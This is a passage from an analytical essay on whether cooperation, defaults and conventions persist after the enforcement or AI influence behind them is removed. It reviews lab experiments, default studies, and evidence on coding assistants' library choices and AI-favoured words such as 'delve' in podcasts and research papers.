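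If the bonus fell to €9 an hour, the work would cost each person more than it earned, so everyone would do better to stop regardless of what the others did. The result therefore covers weaker incentives, but it doesn't show that coordinated effort survives when coordination no longer pays.

Brandts and Cooper found that large increases in the reward helped no more than small ones. That doesn't fit this arithmetic, in which a larger reward should reduce the confidence people need before they try. Perhaps an increase works mainly by giving everyone the same occasion for a fresh start, and a small one does that just as well.

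This result and the Zurich experiment together are good evidence that how people behave after support is withdrawn depends on what they would gain by deviating. The comparison is imperfect because the games differed, and because Fehr and Gächter removed punishment altogether while Brandts and Cooper only reduced a reward. A stricter test would start both kinds of game with the same sort of outside payment and then remove it completely from both.

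### Habits that carry over into other games

Cooperation under enforcement may also change what people want. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested for this by getting people used to one set of rules and then giving them choices that those rules didn't cover.

In the first experiment, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. For one group, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of leading to another with the same partner. Cheating gained a player 1 point immediately, but if the partner never cooperated again, the player lost 3 points in each later round, of which there were seven on average. For the other group, the chance of another round was only one in eight and cheating gained 2 points, so on average a player gained more by cheating than they lost, even if the partner never cooperated again. As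 expected, most people learned to cooperate under the first set of rules and to cheat under the second.

Everyone then made one-off anonymous decisions in which nobody could punish a mean participant or repay a generous one. In one of them, a participant received 100 units of money and could give any amount to a stranger, who had no say. People who had played under the cooperative rules gave away 22.7% on average, and those who had played under the uncooperative rules gave 9.5%.

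Meeting so many cooperative partners might have made participants think the recipients were nice people, and so give them more. To check this, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the exercise online with 237 Americans and told them clearly that the recipients had not played the earlier games. The difference persisted, at 27.4% against 16.5%. In the laboratory, it appeared mainly among people who missed at least one of three questions designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Among the 31 who got all three right, the difference was not statistically significant. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as a sign that people had acquired a reflex, which those who stopped to think could override.

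In a second experiment, with 122 participants, people who were used to cooperative rules were also more willing to spend money punishing someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Living with cooperation seems to have strengthened their will to punish over the forty or so rounds of the experiment, whereas the simulations of metanorms raised the worry that people lose that will when they rarely see a breach.

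In terms of the formula, time spent under cooperative rules left v, the strength of conviction, higher than time spent under uncooperative rules did. It is less clear whether cooperative rules raised v above its starting level. Peysakhovich and Rand had no comparison group that had played under neither set of rules, so part or all of the gap could come from the uncooperative rules making people less generous. They measured generosity straight after the earlier games and told nobody how others had behaved until the end. In Zurich, the students saw their group's total after every round, so someone who began generously soon learned that others hadn't. That difference could explain why a habit seen at Harvard was not visible after ten rounds in Zurich.

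### What a past fine does to later cooperation

Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, measured how much the effect of a fine carries over from one partner to the next. Pairs of strangers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then moved on to new partners. At the start of each pairing, a random draw decided whether players who failed to cooperate would pay a fine. Because the draws were random, the researchers could separate the effects of past and present fines. They analysed 325 opening moves from later in the experiment, when players knew the game well.

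| | No fine in the last pairing | Fine in the last pairing |
|---|---|---|
| No fine now | 14% cooperated | 17% cooperated |
| Fine now | 41% cooperated | 52% cooperated |

A fine raised cooperation by an estimated 36 percentage points in the pairing where it applied and by an estimated 5 points in the next pairing, so roughly a seventh of the effect remained one partner later.

This remainder seems to have come from people passing on the good treatment they had received under the rule, rather than from continuing to obey the rule after it lapsed. A player whose last partner had cooperated was 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, and once the researchers allowed for that, the earlier fine had almost no effect of its own. The size of the remainder fits this explanation, since a fine made a partner 36 points more likely to cooperate, and 13% of 36 is a little under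 5 points.

Galbiati and colleagues go further and argue that kindness can snowball from person to person. They found that players cooperated more if their last partner had faced a fine in the previous pairing, even though the players themselves had not. The estimated effect of 5.6 percentage points is surprisingly large. The earlier fine should have made the partner only about 5 points more likely to cooperate, and if players respond to that increase at a rate of 13%, their own cooperation should rise by less than one point. The margin of error includes an effect that small, so the chain may exist but be too weak to matter much.

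The same three economists, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, later found the opposite effect among inexperienced players. In *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2025), having faced fines in the past made people less cooperative in their early games. The explanation is that players are still learning what sort of group they are in, and a fine makes that harder because a partner who cooperates under threat of one may be decent or may only be avoiding the fine. Meeting a partner who cooperated without a fine raised a player's own cooperation by 10%, and meeting one who cooperated under a fine raised it by only 5%, both compared with meeting a partner who cheated when there was no fine.

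If a group is more decent than its members think, enforcement can therefore keep them from developing the trust that might have replaced it. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one tested experienced players and the other tested beginners, but they make it hard to say in general whether a period of enforcement helps or harms later cooperation.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

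All these results depend on enforcement working while it lasts. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, reported a case in which it backfired. Parents at ten Israeli daycare centres were collecting their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. The centres were in Haifa, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. Six of them introduced a fine for lateness and four did not. More parents then came late at the centres with the fine, and lateness did not go down when those centres dropped it.

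Gneezy and Rustichini argue that penalties usually enter an incomplete contract, one that leaves some consequences unstated. Before the fine, a parent who was often late couldn't be sure whether the staff would resent her or even ask her to leave. A small fine suggested that she could simply pay for being late, and after it was removed she still thought lateness was a minor offence. The formula can represent this as a fall in v, or in the disapproval parents expected, that outlasted the fine. An investigator who measured parents' sense of obligation before the fine and assumed it would be the same afterwards would have wrongly predicted a return to the old punctuality.

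The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, reports doubts about whether the study took place exactly as described. The number of children at each centre apparently stayed the same for all twenty weeks, with no mention of arrivals, departures or illness. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had raised similar concerns with Gneezy and Rustichini long before.

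In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the researchers responded to some of Rubinstein's suggestions. They recorded lateness family by family and obtained permission from the managers for him to telephone them. The study again covered ten centres, six of which charged a fine of 10 shekels for each late pickup. Lateness rose under the fine and was higher still after it ended. But the researchers followed the families for only three weeks afterwards, and they acknowledged that their standard tests were not entirely correct for this kind of data.

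Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, turned the daycare situation into a survey asking people what they would do. Respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, as ordinary deterrence predicts. Hypothetical answers can't settle what parents in Haifa did, and people may not like to admit that they would treat a fine as a fee. The safest reading is still that a sanction can weaken the motive it was meant to support, but may not always do so.

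### Bad norms that outlive their reasons

A convention can also outlast its usefulness. Suppose the office rule of answering messages within ten minutes once helped with urgent orders, but those orders have stopped and the rule is now a nuisance. If a person who replies slowly looks lazy when everyone else replies quickly, the rule still passes the deviation test, even if all the staff would prefer to drop it.

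Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy tested this kind of persistence in an experiment published in 2020. Participants began with a norm that was good for them, and then circumstances changed so that it no longer was. Bad norms tended to survive when participants were unsure what the others wanted, and were much less likely to last when they knew.

This doesn't fit the simplest version of the deviation test, in which knowing other people's preferences makes no difference to someone considering whether to abandon the pattern alone. In practice, people who know that others are unhappy too can expect them to change, and may be willing to change first. The office rule might collapse after one frank meeting, even if the consequences of a single slow reply stayed the same. A self-enforcing pattern that nobody likes is therefore less secure than one people are content with, even if the deviation test gives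 the same result for both.

### From laboratory groups to AI

Fehr and Gächter's result needs the most care when applied to AI, because their students lost all power to punish one another, whereas translators who lose their program can still criticise a colleague for not disclosing. The students' situation therefore corresponds to the case in which neither people nor AI impose sanctions. The fine in Galbiati and colleagues' experiment is a better model of an AI's sanctions, because the rules of the game, not the players, imposed it.

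The Zurich students also learned at the same moment that the rules had changed, and each knew that the others had too. AI companies can change what an assistant praises without telling its users. A translator whose program has stopped prompting her may assume the norm still holds and keep disclosing until she notices that others have stopped. The decline could then take much longer than eight rounds, and its cause could be harder to identify. An unannounced change may even help a convention survive when people want to abandon it, because there is no obvious moment for everyone to drop it together.

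Participants in these experiments knew what each choice would pay, but few people know what they gain or lose from following a habit that an AI encouraged. A translator may see that being open with clients led one to ask for a discount, but not that it led two others to choose her. She could therefore drop a habit that benefits her or keep one that doesn't. The deviation test predicts her behaviour only to the extent that she knows what she gains or loses.

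Most of the laboratory groups had two or four members, and the effect of group size depends on the kind of pattern. In the joint bid example, if colleagues decide independently, each of the other three has to be about 94% likely to do the work before it is worth starting at €12 an hour. With ten people on the bid, each of the other nine has to be about 98% likely. Effort that depends on the least reliable person is therefore more fragile in a large firm than in a laboratory. A shared word doesn't become more fragile in this way, because one colleague among fifty who refuses to use it makes almost no difference to whether the rest understand each other.

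These experiments differ from everyday AI use most in how long they lasted. The sessions in Zurich took about two hours, and the second daycare study ended three weeks after the fine did. People may use the same AI system at work every day for years, which is long enough to form stronger habits than a laboratory can produce, or to forget how they worked without it. None of the experiments ran long enough to show which of these happens, or how quickly either effect would fade.

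## Shifts caused by AI defaults

The effects of a default can last far longer than a laboratory session. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) studied a Swedish state pension plan that began in 2000 in *When Nudges Are Forever*. Savers could pick their own investment funds or leave their money in a default fund. Nearly two decades later, most were still in the group they had started in. Nobody had punished anyone for leaving, so default effects can look self-enforcing, as conventions are.

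A saver may stay in an expensive fund for twenty years because she never looks at the alternatives, although a cheaper fund would leave her better off. Such inertia can preserve a pattern that fails the deviation test. Her choice isn't a convention either, because her pension doesn't grow faster when her neighbours hold the same fund.

### Why people keep defaults

Suppose an AI assistant in an accounting program sets a freelancer's invoices to fall due after 30 days. She might keep that setting for three reasons. Changing it takes effort. She may also read it as advice, assuming the company chose 30 days because it works well. Finally, she judges any other term as a change from 30 days. A 14-day term would bring her money sooner but give her clients less time to pay, and people tend to weigh a change's losses more heavily than its gains.

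All three reasons would still apply if she were the only person using the program. By contrast, a driver alone on the road has no reason to keep right, and a word is useless to someone with nobody to talk to.

A default can imply endorsement by suggesting that most people choose it. Their choices are only evidence that the option is good, and an expert's report could provide the same evidence, so implied endorsement is not an exception. If every other freelancer moved to 14 days because of a tax quirk that didn't apply to her, she would have no reason to follow. In the formula, k is zero for a choice like this, so there is no tipping share unless other people enforce the choice.

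The three causes differ in what they leave behind when the default goes and people have to choose for themselves.

| Cause | What is left once people have to choose |
|---|---|
| Saved effort | Nothing, if both options now take one click |
| Implied endorsement | The belief that the option is good, until something corrects it |
| Reference point | Reluctance to give the option up, among people who already have it |

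### Settings that stay on and choices made again

"The default's effect lasted" can mean that the old setting is still in force or that people chose the same option again. Suppose a company that makes a meeting assistant stops switching on transcription for new customers. Existing customers' calls still produce transcripts because their setting hasn't changed. If the company instead made every customer choose again and most chose transcripts, transcription would continue because of their new choice.

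The Swedish result is mainly of the first kind, since a saver who does nothing keeps her current funds. It is good evidence that inertia can last for decades, but it doesn't show which funds those savers would choose from a form with no default.

The distinction also affects what remains after an AI default is withdrawn. If a company changes only what its assistant preselects, old settings and saved templates stay as they were. If it cancels the assistant, it loses the settings stored there, and its staff have to choose again. The same default could therefore have a lasting effect in the first case and none in the second, even if the staff's preferences were identical.

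### What happened when researchers removed a default

*The Effects of Nudges* (Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse, 2021) tested how people choose once a default is removed by questioning the same people on two consecutive days. In the first two experiments, with 1,077 and 1,036 participants, people chose between a 7-minute questionnaire and a 12-minute one that paid no more but would help the researchers. The longer version was already selected for half of them on the first day and for none of them on the second.

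In the third experiment, 969 participants made ten imaginary purchases in an online supermarket, each time choosing from two unhealthy products and two healthier ones. On the first day, half the participants saw one of the healthier products enlarged and preselected. The table shows how many people chose the longer questionnaire, or how often they chose that healthier product.

| | Day 1, with default | Day 1, without | Day 2, had default on day 1 | Day 2, never had it |
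|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, first experiment | 57.2% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 45.6% |
| Questionnaire, second experiment | 64.3% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 53.2% |
| Healthier food | 29.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% | 23.5% |

The default moved only a few people in a hundred towards the longer questionnaire, but nearly all of that effect remained a day later. With food, the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 2, which could be chance. The second experiment is the most convincing of the three. In the first, the carry-over narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers had nearly tripled their sample after early data showed no clear effect of the default on day one. Adding participants this way makes a false positive more likely.

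It isn't clear why the food default failed to carry over. The food choices were imaginary, whereas the longer questionnaire took five real minutes, and people made ten choices a day instead of one. Any of these differences could be responsible.

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suspected that people who had accepted the default came to think they liked long questionnaires. In the second experiment, people who took the longer version rated it higher afterwards than those who didn't, at 5.1 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. But people who already like long questionnaires are more likely to choose them, and average attitudes were no different with the default than without it. That doesn't rule out an effect, because the default changed the choices of only about 9% of people. Even if it raised each of their ratings by the full 1.2 points, the group average would have risen by only a tenth of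 a point, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

In two later experiments, reported in *The effect of transparency on the temporal spillover effect of default nudges* (2023), van Rookhuijzen, de Vet and Adriaanse told some participants why the longer version of a questionnaire was preselected. People who know that a default influenced them have less reason to conclude that they like questionnaires, yet the effect still carried over to the next day in both experiments. People may simply like to act as they did before. The researchers also disclosed an earlier, very similar study in which nothing carried over, so the effect isn't dependable even for questionnaires.

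Evidence that a default's effect carries over to a different choice is harder to find. In the earlier experiments that Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues reviewed, defaults that changed one decision had no effect on a related later one, or had the opposite effect. In *Altruism Begets Altruism*, Heger and Slonim (2022) report an exception. They gave 415 American online workers either a dollar to keep or a $1.50 donation to the charity CARE, and later let them swap. Of those who started with the donation, 36% ended up giving, compared with 17% of those who started with the cash. Everyone then decided, with no default, whether to give to a different charity, and 40% of the donation group gave, compared with 32% of the cash group.

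The 8-point difference is weak evidence by itself because it is statistically significant only on a lenient, one-sided test. Heger and Slonim base their larger claim on dividing it by the first-round difference. The default led an extra 19 people in every hundred to give in the first round. If the extra 8 givers in the second round all came from those 19, choosing to give once raised a person's chance of giving again by about 41 percentage points. In a separate experiment, with a week between the decisions and a reminder of the first, the estimate was 33 points. When they adjusted for demographic differences, it fell to 22 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the effect on the amount given persisted.

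Other participants could not swap. Those forced to donate were no more likely to give later than those forced to keep the cash. Heger and Slonim conclude that the act of choosing influences later giving. If they are right, an AI that acts for someone automatically should change her later choices less than one that offers her a draft she can reject.

Participants in these experiments couldn't see what anyone else chose, so any effect that carried over came from their own earlier experience. In an office, people can see what their colleagues do. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues describe a workplace study in which a two-week default encouraged people to work standing up, and some of the effect remained two months later. The data were for the group as a whole, so they can't show whether individuals had formed a habit or were standing because their colleagues were.

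### Coding assistants and the cost of being different

Software developers often have reason to care which tools others choose, because they review one another's code, take over one another's projects and rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people maintain. If an AI's default determines which language or library a team starts with, the team can end up with a seeded convention.

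*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured how strong these defaults were by giving eight language models programming tasks without naming a language. Each model used Python for 90% to 97% of standard test problems. The models were also asked for the initial code of five projects that needed speed or close control of the machine, for which Python is a poor fit. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work. For web servers, 88% of responses used the Flask library and 9% used FastAPI, a newer rival that was gaining users faster.

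A developer who took the models' choice of language as advice would often have been misled. When Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank the best languages for the five projects, only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model mostly used.

The eight models are now old, and assistants that work inside existing projects behave differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that AI coding agents had proposed to public projects. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than the earlier results would suggest. But only 1.3% of the proposals added a library to a project's list of requirements, so much of the variety may reflect what the 1,832 projects already used. An assistant's default matters most when a project is new, since the assistant later works mostly with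 the libraries already there.

AI can also put unusual choices at a greater disadvantage. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems. The best model solved 80% at the first attempt in Python, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two languages with few users. In trials with larger programs, those built with mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche tools often needed five to ten. Gu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which developers choose what AI handles well, publish more code in it, and so give later models more to learn from. They measured the models' success but not developers' choices, so the loop is still a hypothesis. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025), which covers 170 libraries, recommends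 that developers consider AI's proficiency when choosing tools, which is the first step in that loop.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) tracked people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code. Before adoption they worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, and in the month they adopted it the number rose by about 2.5. The increase had halved a month later and faded towards zero in the second half of the first year. So an agent can make an unfamiliar language easier to try, as well as making a popular one more attractive. It is unclear why people then went back. They may have finished the projects they were trying out, or found it hard to keep up a language that nobody around them used.

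In a hypothetical example of the deviation test, an AI assistant started a six-person team's web service in Flask. One developer thinks FastAPI would suit her part better and save her two hours a week. Her colleagues don't know FastAPI, so she would spend four extra hours a week on explanations and handovers, and she would lose another hour because the assistant writes Flask code better than FastAPI code. If she switched alone, she would therefore lose a net three hours a week.

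An AI assistant started the convention of using Flask in a team of six developers. Even without the assistant, a developer who switched to another framework alone would lose two hours because the other five still use Flask. The convention is therefore self-enforcing, although each developer might save two hours if all six switched together.

An AI's default choice of library can become a self-enforcing convention only among programmers who work together. On standard test problems, Twist and colleagues found that models imported NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks where the reference solution didn't use it. A programmer who accepts this import in a script that only she will run is not following a convention, because if the assistant disappeared, she would lose nothing by writing her next script without NumPy.

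Inertia can also look like convention in a team. The six developers may stay with Flask only because switching would mean rewriting two years of code, a reason each of them would also have if they worked alone. Their choices on a new project with no old code can distinguish the two explanations. If they pick Flask again because the others know it, they are following a convention. If each picks something different, the old code was keeping them on Flask.

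### Defaults that carry values

Some AI defaults reflect a view about how people should treat each other. An assistant's first draft of an apology may or may not admit fault, its draft of a consent form may ask for permission or presume it, and its draft of a reference letter may praise freely or sparingly. Whether other people's choices matter depends on the document.

Suppose a country's law lets youth football clubs either ask parents before publishing photos of their children or publish unless parents object. The clubs in one league used to publish unless parents objected, but most now use a form, written by an AI drafting tool, with an empty box for parents to tick if they agree. Some parents forget to tick the box, so the clubs have fewer photos to publish.

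If the drafting tool were removed, a club secretary would gain by going back to the old wording, even if no other club did, because she would have more photos and doesn't need her form to match theirs. The new wording is therefore not a convention. She will keep the box if she thinks parents ought to be asked. Otherwise, she will keep it only if parents would complain, which they may be more likely to do if every other club asks them first. In that case, the tool has helped to create a sanction-dependent norm that parents now enforce.

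She will probably open last year's file and change the date. The empty box could then stay on the form for years without anyone believing in it or enforcing it, until somebody has to write a new form. Counting all forms would therefore make the tool's influence look intact, so it is better to look at forms that clubs have written from scratch since the tool disappeared.

The wording of an apology matters mainly to two people. If someone reads a draft that admits her mistake, considers cutting the admission and decides to keep it, Heger and Slonim's results suggest that she may be a little more candid next time. They suggest no such change if the assistant sends the apology automatically. This extrapolates from small donations by strangers online, and an apology to a friend may affect a person more or less.

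Reference letters are different because readers compare them. If an assistant's drafts call nearly every candidate "exceptional", readers learn to discount the word and start to read "very good" as a warning. A referee who returns to measured praise while others do not harms her own candidate, so the inflated style would persist after the assistant was removed, even if every referee disliked it. The style is self-enforcing in the same way as contributing nothing in a public goods game, because exaggeration helps a candidate whatever the other referees write.

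The assistant might instead draft restrained letters. Even if all the referees preferred that everyone write honestly, each could help her candidate by adding a little more praise than the others. Once the assistant stopped supplying restrained drafts, the restraint would last only if referees believed in it or readers penalised exaggeration.

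## Shifts caused by AI wording

A word that people pick up from an AI can fall out of use, even though wording may seem the AI-induced shift most likely to last without the AI. Lewis developed his theory of convention to explain language. English speakers say "cup" because other English speakers do, and they would go on saying it if nobody ever corrected anyone. The AI-favoured word that researchers have followed most closely is "delve", which ChatGPT used far more often than people did in the first years after its release in November 2022. The word spread into people's speech within eighteen months, but by early 2026 people were saying it less than they probably would have if ChatGPT had never existed.

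### "Delve" in podcasts

A count of AI-favoured words in written text can't show whether people have adopted them, because an AI may have written the text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in speech. For the July 2026 version of the paper, they collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published since 2017. They kept the 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which at least two people took turns talking and a program trained on human ratings scored the talk as spontaneous.

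A synthetic control was used to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. It is a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path as "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. The average leaves out words close in meaning to "delve", since people might have replaced those with "delve", and words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or unusually rarely. The estimated effect is the gap between the use of "delve" and this average after the release.

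| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months recorded, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the estimate | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is the best supported of these results. Its margin of error runs from 22% to 63%. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for 100 ordinary words, none differed as much from its own estimate. The 35% fall in the mixed sample has a margin of error from 7% to 57%. Use of "delve" never rose in sports podcasts.

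Like "delve", other words became more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose in frequency in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Some later declined, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech, found the same convergence with AI wording, according to the review in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

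### Twelve rounds with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot was enough to change the words people use. In each of twelve rounds, a participant saw six pictures and had to pick the one the chatbot described. After each round, the participant described the picture aloud. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", the chatbot always used the same randomly chosen word.

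After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. When they had to choose between the two words as a label for a picture, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

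Because the words were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But nobody gained by copying its wording after the game, since a future player would understand "mug" as easily as "cup". The experiment therefore shows the effect of habit over a few minutes. Yakura and colleagues describe such words as internalised, meaning that people now use them unprompted. This differs from internalising a value, since participants could hardly have formed a conviction about a pattern they hadn't noticed.

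### The same words in research papers

Research papers show the same rise and fall. Geng and Trotta (*Human-LLM Coevolution*, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the online archive arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and several similar words became rarer from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named them as signs of ChatGPT. But "significant", which Geng and Trotta had linked to ChatGPT that spring, kept becoming more common.

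*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Delve" was nearly as common in papers that never mentioned language models (0.59) as in those that did (0.76), so quotations from chatbots can't account for the peak. Of the 17 AI-associated words that Kosch and colleagues tested, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026.

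CHI prose also became denser, and this change did not reverse. Average word length had stayed close to 5.2 letters for nearly forty years but reached 5.8 in 2026. Scores on a standard test of reading ease fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026. Text that scores below 30 counts as very difficult.

The denser style appeared too early to be a convention that AI started. Kosch and colleagues place the turn in word choice around 2021, and authors submitted that year's papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. CHI also abolished its page limits in 2021. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up a change already under way. The style's persistence is therefore poor evidence about what happens to a change that AI starts.

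Most AI-favoured words have not fallen at all. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers. They found 796 that surged after 2022, 71 that rose and then dropped, and 199 that declined. "Underscore" is among the words that surged. In the biomedical archive PubMed Central, the share of papers containing it grew from 3.6% in 2022 to about 20% in 2024, as Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*

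These figures don't show that the words would last without AI, because authors still write with it. Kousha and Thelwall say they can't separate text an AI wrote or edited from a wider change in how people write. Plain words such as "good", "show" and "happen", which AI editing tends to replace, have declined in papers, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in speech among the words ChatGPT avoids. So much of the change in papers probably comes from software replacing words, while authors' own vocabulary has changed less.

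Evidence from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, is harder to interpret. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 AI-favoured words in 3.8 million answers. Use of these words rose by about 29% on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the third where they had edited the most. People who are used to revising their answers may use AI less, or they may remove its words. Liu couldn't distinguish between these explanations because the data didn't show who used AI.

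### Why "delve" fell

The decline of "delve" has two main explanations. AI models may have stopped using the word, so people saw it less often and copied it less from AI drafts. Or people may have begun to avoid it because readers took it as a sign of AI writing.

Newer models use "delve" less. Yakura and colleagues had several OpenAI models revise the same kind of research abstract. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. The factor was 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word less than people do.

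Kosch and colleagues think this explains what happened at CHI. They argue that authors avoiding AI-sounding words would have dropped all of them, but "underscore" kept rising even though researchers had listed it with "delve" as a sign of AI. In *Beyond Via* (2026), Geng, Dong and Poibeau report similar changes in words that aren't known as signs of AI. "Together" became rarer in arXiv abstracts and then much more common, apparently because older models seldom use it and newer ones use it often. "Via" and "beyond" rose clearly in titles only from 2025, when models that use them frequently were being adopted.

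The em dash's continued growth also counts against the avoidance explanation. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) notes that readers now associate it with AI, and by June 2025 the magazine *Salon* had published "AI Can't Have My Em Dash". Yet its use kept growing in the discussion sections of medical preprints. By the third quarter of 2025, 23.5% of those papers had one, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026). Some researchers will have written their papers months earlier, but a sign of AI doesn't seem to disappear just because people know about it.

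People may also be less watchful for AI-associated words than the avoidance explanation requires. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style. Several AI-associated words appeared about 15 to 30 times each in those drafts, and participants removed each word only twice. They may not have known that the words were associated with AI, or may have thought they sounded natural.

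The timing of the fall, however, fits avoidance better than a change in the models. Geng and Trotta note that "delve" began to decline in abstracts in April 2024, before GPT-4o came out in May. GPT-4o still heavily overused the word, so it could have slowed the spread of "delve" but would hardly have pushed it back to its old level. If authors submitted the 2026 CHI papers in September 2025, as the conference's usual timetable suggests, they had had GPT-5 for only about a month, which is too short for it to explain much of the fall, though they could have been using other companies' models.

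The decline in speech is even harder to explain by changes in the models alone. If people had only stopped hearing "delve" from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal. In the mixed sample of podcasts, its use fell 35% below normal, slightly lower than if every speaker had used the word as rarely as GPT-5 does. The margin of error is wide, but the fall suggests that people were avoiding the word. Yakura and colleagues consider this plausible and think that changes in the models also contributed.

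This evidence suggests that authors' avoidance started the decline of a few notorious words, and newer models then helped keep them out of written text. For less notorious words, the models' tendencies seem to matter most. Authors can also avoid a word while still using AI. When Geng and Trotta asked a model to revise abstracts without "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it used them much less but didn't stop completely.

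### Readers who mark down AI-sounding prose

Avoiding AI-sounding wording makes sense only if readers recognise AI writing and think less of it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these frequent users detect AI writing accurately and look for signs such as a flowery tone and a neat conclusion.

Evidence that readers penalise AI writing is fairly strong, although most of it comes from studies that told them an AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It adds that the penalty appears when readers believe some of the texts around them are AI-written and others aren't. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who learned of an AI's role often questioned the author's credibility,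 and some objected to a "mechanical" style.

The penalty isn't universal. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story and varied only whether a label credited a human, an AI or nobody. The AI label didn't reliably lower their ratings. Readers of a story may care mainly about whether they enjoy it, while readers of a research paper or a letter of condolence also want to know that the author meant what they wrote.

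A reader who distrusts a report full of "delve" is imposing what Posner and Rasmusen call an informational sanction, because the reader is trying to avoid relying on careless work. This penalty can outweigh the help an AI gives. Suppose "delve" is worth 0.3 to a writer because an assistant suggests it, and another 0.1 because she likes the word. Once the word's bad reputation lowers that value by 0.6, she is better off by 0.2 if she replaces it, even though the assistant still suggests it.

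Such a penalty should weaken if models keep avoiding "delve", because the word will become a less reliable sign of AI writing. People who like it will then have less reason to hold back, and its use should drift back towards its old level. If its use stays low for many years, people are probably avoiding it from habit, or because it is still seen as a sign of AI when it no longer is one. Meanwhile, people who have always used the word can be wrongly suspected of using AI. Yakura and colleagues worry that this will harm people writing in a second language, who gain a lot from AI help with formal English.

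"Showcase" may be the better candidate for a word that stays common after AI models stop overusing it. Its use fell at CHI after 2024 but stayed elevated in podcasts, and GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that marked earlier models. But the podcast data end less than nine months after GPT-5's release, and many speakers probably kept reading text from other models. Even if "showcase" lasts, the reason may be that people copy what they hear, not that they would lose anything by choosing another word.

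### Which words people have to share

Lewis's account of language concerns what words mean. English speakers need to agree roughly on what "delve" and "explore" mean, and they agreed long before ChatGPT. Someone who switches from one word to the other still follows the same conventions, and her listeners understand her just as well.

This is why people gain almost nothing by choosing the same synonym as others, and k in the formula is close to zero. If 95% of an office said "delve", the other 5% would lose nothing by saying "explore".

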